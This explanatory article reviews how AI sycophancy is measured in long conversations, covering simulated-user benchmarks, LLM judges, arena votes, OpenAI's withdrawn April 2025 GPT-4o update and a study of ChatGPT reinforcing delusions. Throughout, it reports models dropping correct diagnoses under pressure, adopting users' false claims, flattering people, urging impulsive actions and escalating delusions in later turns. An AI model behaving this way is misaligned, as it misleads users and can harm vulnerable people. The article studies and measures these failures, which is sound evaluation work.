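Guo and colleagues also removed the correct answer, so that the model should have kept choosing "none of the above". They report that this was harder, and that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell 29.5 points on the journal cases. But they calculate the drop from its accuracy when the correct answer was available, which is a different task. A two-step version avoids this problem. After GPT-5.2 rightly rejected one wrong diagnosis, it accepted a second wrong one 20% of the time and a correct one 93% of the time. It responded to suggestions partly on their merits, but a patient who suggested several wrong diagnoses could still persuade it to accept one.

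Models sometimes change their answer after a single objection. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients objected to a diagnosis for three turns without adding clinical information. Of the diagnoses that changed, 70.5% changed at the first objection for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. Gemma-3-27B changed more gradually, with 38.4% of its diagnoses changed after one objection and 71.0% after three. For most of these models, a developer could have found most of the problem with a two-reply conversation. The failures in FIGS came later partly because its simulated users applied pressure more gradually.

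Changing an answer doesn't always make it worse, and models take account of how much support a suggestion has. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models the written opinions of five clinicians and found that accuracy rose as more of the clinicians supported the correct diagnosis. But when models abandoned a correct diagnosis, they switched to a wrong one more often than they declined to answer.

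### When a second turn helps

Conversation does not always make models worse. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason about images. In the single-turn version, the user asks a question and asserts a wrong answer in the same message. In the multi-turn version, the model answers first, and then the user asserts the wrong answer. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly without pressure.

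The models' reasoning was more sycophantic in the single-turn version on three of the four sets of questions: reading clocks, mathematics and racial stereotypes. On the fourth set, yes-or-no questions about pathology images, the average rate rose from 63.6% in a single turn to 71.1% in two.

The average also depends heavily on one model. Grok 4.2 adopted the user's wrong answer 36.9% of the time in a single turn and 10.8% of the time after it had given its own answer. The five-model average fell from 39.4% to 36.8%, but without Grok it rose from 40.0% to 43.3%.

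When a user objects after the model has answered, the model's own reasoning is already in the conversation, whereas there is no such reasoning when the wrong answer comes with the question. Another of Islam and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They took single-turn cases in which a model had adopted the wrong answer, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, and let it answer again. This corrected 79.2% of the answers in mathematics but only 31.4% on pathology images, the one set where a second turn made things worse.

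Whether a second turn helps or hurts depends on what it adds. In Islam and colleagues' test, it adds the model's own correct work and one objection. In Laban and Hayashi's test, the model's earlier replies often contain guesses it made before it had the facts, and it builds on them. SPINE adds up to 24 new arguments, each written in response to the previous reply. All three tests are multi-turn, but a developer can't use the result of one to predict the result of another.

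This experiment also shows that a single-turn test can measure how often a model goes along with a false claim, with no need for a long conversation. When the opening message asserted something false, the five models went along with it in their first reply between 17% and 60% of the time.

### Simulated users

A simulated user makes these experiments affordable but can introduce errors. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred of their conversations by hand and found that the user model or the programs that processed the replies had made mistakes in fewer than 5%. The mistakes put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations. The check shows that the simulator followed its instructions, but people may behave differently, and Laban and Hayashi say that their conversations do not represent real ones. They suspect that real users would cause larger drops, because their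 simulated user always supplied everything needed and stayed on topic.

SPINE probably errs in the other direction. Few people would argue about stoplights for 25 turns, and those who did might eventually accept the explanation. SPINE's collapse rates measure how much pressure a model can withstand, not how often it gives in to ordinary users.

Changing the simulated user can also change the result a great deal. In SPINE, Tang and colleagues tested four versions of the simulated user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the same 100 false premises.

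| Simulated user | Collapsed by reply 5 | Collapsed by reply 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, free to choose among 24 tactics | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, with the same tactics | 46% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, limited to four tactics | 33% | 81% |
| Fixed scripts | 20% | not run |

A developer using fixed scripts would have recorded less than half as many failures by the fifth reply. Scripted messages can't be adapted to the assistant's last point, so the test may be too easy.

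Pulipaka and colleagues also ran three assistants against three different simulators. Sycophancy rates hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, failed in 67% to 72% of conversations, depending on the simulator. These simulators all followed the same detailed plans, which probably left them less room to differ than the ones in SPINE. Coldness rates varied more. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in 17% of conversations with the default simulator and 42% with GPT-6 Astra, which repeated the user's feelings more often and so gave the assistant more chances to ignore them.

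Neither comparison includes real people, so agreement among simulators may only mean that language models imitate users in similar ways. Simulation can change which version wins, as some of Li and colleagues' self-chats did. A developer can check by collecting a smaller set of conversations with people and seeing whether the same version wins.

### Judges of long conversations

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by having people label some of the same material. The judges below were given different tasks, and their agreement figures are on different scales, so the table does not rank them.

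| Judge | What it reads | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, sycophancy score from 1 to 4 | The whole conversation | Median of three people | Weighted κ = 0.75 |
| The same judge on new conversations | The whole conversation | One person | Weighted κ = 0.63 |
| Tang and colleagues in SPINE, collapse or not | The latest message and reply | One person, 100 replies | 88%, κ = 0.76 |
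| Islam and colleagues, answer changed or not | The replies with and without pressure | Each of three people, 200 items | κ = 0.90 to 0.93 |

Weighted κ gives partial credit for scores that are close. In FIGS, pairs of people reached only 0.60, and Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because the median of three people's scores is less noisy than any one person's. Agreement between each person and the other two ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. The judge's 0.63 on new conversations is within that range, so it seems to be about as reliable as one careful person.

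The judge in SPINE reads only the latest exchange, along with the false belief and its correction. This makes its task easier, but it cannot detect a reply that contradicts an earlier one. A single mistaken "collapse" verdict also ends the conversation and counts as a failure. If the judge wrongly reported a collapse in just 1% of sound replies, a model that never gave in would appear to collapse in 22% of 25-reply conversations. The human check covered equal numbers of collapses and holds, and there were 12 disagreements in 100. Tang and colleagues tried to limit false alarms by telling the judge not to count partial or conditional concessions.

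A judge can also label replies sycophantic when they aren't. Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval, an older test in which a model answers a maths or medical question and then receives an objection. GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 exchanges as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same replies and flagged 40, and only 29 exchanges were flagged by both. The researchers read the 20 exchanges that Gemini had flagged and their own judge had passed. In nine, the model had rightly corrected a mistake, which SycEval counts as sycophancy. In the other 11, it had kept its correct answer, but the grader had marked it wrong because of the wording or format.

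Some disagreements between judges depend on which model they are judging. Islam and colleagues' two main judges found sycophantic reasoning in an average of 42.5% of GPT-5.4 Mini's responses and 46.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini 3 Flash, a third judge used only to break ties, found it in 70.1% and 31.1%. A developer who relied on Gemini alone would have concluded that GPT-5.4 Mini was more than twice as sycophantic as Claude.

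### Early randomness

Two conversations that start with the same message can soon be about different things. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 scenarios three times with each of three assistants and compared the transcripts in pairs. Only 2% of the pairs were essentially the same conversation. According to another model's analysis, 69% of the differences came from the simulated user and 21% from the assistant.

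Lowering the temperature reduces unreliability less in conversations than in single replies. Laban and Hayashi found that setting it to zero removed 50% to 80% of the unreliability when the model received the complete instruction at once. In conversation, a gap of around 30 points between good and bad runs remained even with the temperature at zero for both the user and the assistant. Small differences that remain at zero temperature can change an early reply, and the rest of the conversation builds on that reply.

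A single transcript can teach a developer only a limited amount, because the same scenario can get a different verdict when it is rerun. In the sycophancy scenarios that Pulipaka and colleagues reran, the judge gave different verdicts to 29% of pairs of conversations from the same scenario. With the same overall failure rates, about 47% of pairs would have differed if the scenario had made no difference. The correlation between runs of the same scenario was therefore about 0.4, and three runs of 100 scenarios gave about as much information as 170 independent conversations. The overall failure rates were much steadier than individual verdicts, varying by 3 to 5 percentage points between runs of the 100 scenarios.

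SPINE's analysis of persuasion tactics also uses clustered data, with 15,771 turns from 1,200 conversations. The benchmark's collapse rates are based on 100 questions per set, so the difference between Claude's 74% and GPT-5.6 Terra's 65% on false premises is only about 1.4 standard errors, treating the two samples as independent. Islam and colleagues handle clustering well. Their 13,548 responses come from 388 questions, and they calculate their intervals by resampling questions rather than responses.

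### Counting failures or asking for a preference

After running the conversations, a developer can count how many contain a defined failure or ask raters which of two conversations is better. Counting again requires less data for a known fault. Detecting the difference in sycophancy between Gemini and Grok with 80% power would take about 23 conversations from each model with perfect checkers, or 54 from each with perfect raters choosing the better conversation.

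A preference also depends on how raters weigh one fault against another. Data from FIGS can illustrate this. With the original prompt, 46% of conversations were sycophantic and 6% were cold, including 2% that were both. With the accuracy prompt, 11% were sycophantic and 18% were cold. Suppose raters always choose a conversation without a fault over one with a fault, and otherwise pick at random.

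| What the raters object to | Win rate of the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy only | 68% |
| Either fault, equally | 61% |
| Coldness only | 44% |

The conversations are the same in all three rows. A developer who saw only the win rate could not tell whether the prompt had failed to reduce sycophancy or had side effects that raters disliked. The win rate would be even lower if some raters enjoyed the flattery.

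A count avoids this confusion but misses any behaviour its definition excludes. If Pulipaka and colleagues had counted only sycophancy, the accuracy prompt would have looked like a pure improvement. SPINE's definition of collapse has a similar gap. When the simulated user claimed that people from Vietnam are generally thieves, one model replied that a traveller need not believe this but should "act as if they are". The reply did not count as a collapse because it did not assert the stereotype, but Tang and colleagues caught it with a separate flag for discriminatory advice. A rater asked for an overall preference might have objected to it without such a rule.

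For the Lisbon assistant, the developer could start with the two failures in RankJudge's list that a single turn can't show: contradicting an earlier turn and dropping an instruction. A checker would count how many plans send the wheelchair user up a flight of steps and how many final budgets change the hotel price. Separate raters could read the same conversations in pairs, choose the one in each pair they would rather have had, and say why. If the retrained version makes fewer of these mistakes but wins only half the comparisons, the raters' reasons may show whether they overlooked the mistakes or disliked something else that the retraining changed.

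## What deployed systems have shown

Experiments with simulated users can show that an assistant is sycophantic, but not what happens when such an assistant passes its developer's tests and reaches the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that trial users had liked, then started withdrawing it within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

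OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

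OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who gives a thumbs-up when ChatGPT encourages a rash plan does not yet know how the plan will turn out.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, a live trial that gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as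 emotional reliance.

OpenAI's good test results conflicted with a few testers' impressions, and it released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

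OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to interactive testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI did not mention conversation length in any of these commitments.

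### Possible reasons for the miss

People in the A/B test used the new version in ordinary conversations of any length, so the case is not evidence that a single-turn format hides sycophancy. The metrics included choices between side-by-side replies, but OpenAI's account omits the win rate and how many of those choices came after earlier turns.

The trial also produced a favourable result, whereas the imagined developer's 51% was a null result. If users like being agreed with, more of their votes would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

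Several explanations fit what happened, and more than one may be true.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Users noticed the flattery and liked it | Trained checkers find more flattery in the replies users preferred |
| The flattery appeared mainly in later turns | The two versions differ in whole conversations but not in first replies |
| Serious harm was too rare for a small trial | Harmful conversations were about as rare in the trial as after the release |
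| Nobody measured sycophancy | A count of sycophantic replies in the trial data shows the increase |

OpenAI reported none of these comparisons in its two statements. It said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour, which supports the last explanation. A single-turn test for sycophancy might have caught part of the problem, since models often go along with a false claim in an opening message.

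Testing could also have missed rare harms. Suppose the update seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each week. A one-week trial with 20,000 users would include about two such cases, too few to affect an average rating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would have produced about 50,000 cases a week.

The case is still strong evidence that users can approve of an assistant that behaves badly enough for its developer to withdraw it. A high win rate therefore does not show that an assistant is safe to release, whether raters see one reply or a whole conversation.

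### How long arena conversations are

Public arenas publish data that companies usually keep private, including how long each conversation had lasted when the visitor voted. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In 88.7% of 137,113 votes that named a winner, the visitor had sent only one message. Visitors sent at least one more message before voting in 15,552 conversations. In 15,357 conversations, they kept chatting after the vote, so those votes could not reflect how the rest of the conversation went.

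LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that on the larger Arena site in mid-2025, 17.8% of first votes in a session came after more than one turn. First votes make up about 70% of all votes, and later votes follow turns carried over from earlier in the session, so about 58% of all votes (0.70 × 0.82) were based on a single exchange.

Most of the multi-turn conversations were probably still short. If first votes in 2025 still came after an average of 1.3 turns, as votes did in January 2024, the multi-turn conversations averaged about 2.7 turns, too few to reveal much of the sycophancy found in experiments with simulated users.

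Votes after longer conversations also differ from other votes in ways unrelated to the models' memory. Chiang and colleagues explain that visitors who cannot choose after the first replies can keep chatting until they find a winner, so multi-turn votes may include an unusually large share of pairs whose first replies were about equally good.

### Rankings based on longer conversations

Arena publishes a separate ranking for multi-turn votes. The table compares 2026 scores from that ranking with those from Arena's ranking on all votes. The model names come from matching company, price and score with a list by Arena (2026). The possible ranks, which Arena calls the rank spread, run from the best to the worst rank a model could have, given every model's confidence interval.

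| Model | All votes: score | Number of votes | Possible ranks | Multi-turn: score | Number of votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | 1564 ± 25 | 605 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 1545 ± 12 | 2,927 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 1525 ± 15 | 1,843 | 1–11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 | 1505 ± 7 | 9,462 | 3–30 |

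The same three models lead the rankings on all votes and on multi-turn votes, in the same order. Their intervals are about two and a half times as wide in the multi-turn ranking, because only about 14% of their votes are multi-turn. Claude Opus 5.5 is fourth on all votes but outside the top ten on multi-turn votes. That drop could easily be noise, since even the model in eleventh place on multi-turn votes could rank anywhere from third to 41st.

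Some models may differ more in longer conversations. Carbon led Flash by 29 points on all votes and by 59 on multi-turn votes. However, Carbon had only 605 multi-turn votes, so the 59-point lead could be off by about 26 points either way.

Models with close scores are much harder to tell apart. On 22 November 2026, Carbon led Argon by 7 points on all votes, a gap that takes nearly 20,000 direct comparisons to detect. If 14% of votes are multi-turn, getting that many multi-turn votes would take about 140,000 comparisons of the two models. The site had 9.2 million votes by then, but with 427 models, each pair had an average of about 100 votes, of which perhaps 14 were multi-turn.

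LMArena also checked how counting votes from later in a session affects scores. In the 2025 data, this lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Both models usually continue from the previous winner's reply, so these later votes are closer to a fixed-context test than to one where each model continues from its own replies.

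The performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped less when the inherited reply came from another Gemini model. LMArena suggests that Gemini models perform better when the context contains mostly Gemini replies. But the reply was inherited because it had just won a vote, so those sessions may have involved users or questions that favoured Gemini models anyway.

Formatting also matters less in votes on longer conversations. After adjusting for which models wrote the replies and for features such as length and vocabulary, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than the other reply had 15.8% higher odds of winning in single-turn votes and 3.1% higher odds in multi-turn votes. For two otherwise equal models, those odds correspond to win rates of 53.7% and 50.8%. More varied vocabulary had a similar association with winning in both groups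 (16.2% and 13.7% higher odds).

If retraining mainly makes a model use more bold text, its developer might therefore see a clear win in single-turn votes but almost none in multi-turn votes. The data cannot show that longer conversations make users care less about formatting, because users choose whether to continue.

### The same model name two months apart

Votes record what users like, so researchers who want to know whether an assistant harms users have to grade its behaviour directly. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They took 14 opening messages from a benchmark called SpiralBench. The messages covered conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and open-ended speculation. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking, and each conversation ran for 20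 turns.

They tested each model on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand, and through the API, the interface that programs use. This produced 56 conversations. Two research assistants checked every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply in early October 2025.

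| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-5 behaved much less harmfully than ChatGPT-4o on the website, a difference of 3.7 standard errors if the two sets of conversations are independent. Their helpful behaviour differed by less than one standard error. ChatGPT-4o also behaved much worse through the API than on the website, so a developer who tests only through the API may misjudge what users experience.

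SpiralBench had run the same opening messages through the API in mid-August, using the same name for ChatGPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues compared those conversations with their own, using GPT-5's grades for both. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. The research assistants' grades for October showed only 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour.

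ChatGPT-4o's results through the API were about the same in both months, so a change in the test probably does not explain the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, and the company had probably switched versions. Kaplan objects that such studies do not state how small a change they could detect. This omission is a serious problem for interpreting a null result, but it matters less for a reversal this large.

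The reversal also matters when a developer checks single-turn tests against long conversations. If the developer runs the two tests two months apart under one model name, the results may disagree because the model changed. For the same reason, a correlation measured in August may no longer hold in October.

Kirgis and colleagues did not ask raters to choose between single replies, so nobody knows whether a single-turn preference test would have detected the reversal. But their turn-by-turn grades from October give some idea of what first replies can reveal.

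| Comparison | Behaviour | Early turns | Later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, website | Reinforcing delusions, escalating | Similar | ChatGPT-4o much worse |
| ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, website | Suggesting outside help | ChatGPT-4o does so more | ChatGPT-5 does so more |
| ChatGPT-4o, API and website | Reinforcing delusions, escalating | API worse | Similar |

Depending on the behaviour and the pair of models, a judge who saw only the early turns would have missed a difference, favoured the model that later did worse, or mistaken a temporary difference for a permanent one. There were only 14 conversations per condition, and the two research assistants' grades for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41. The simulated user was also unusually easy to lead, so the scores do not show how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour.

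The research assistants' notes describe similar changes within single conversations. In one about mania or psychosis, ChatGPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help for the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly around turn seven. In one about a conspiracy theory, ChatGPT-5 mostly reinforced the user's delusions at first, but later changed the subject and suggested outside help.
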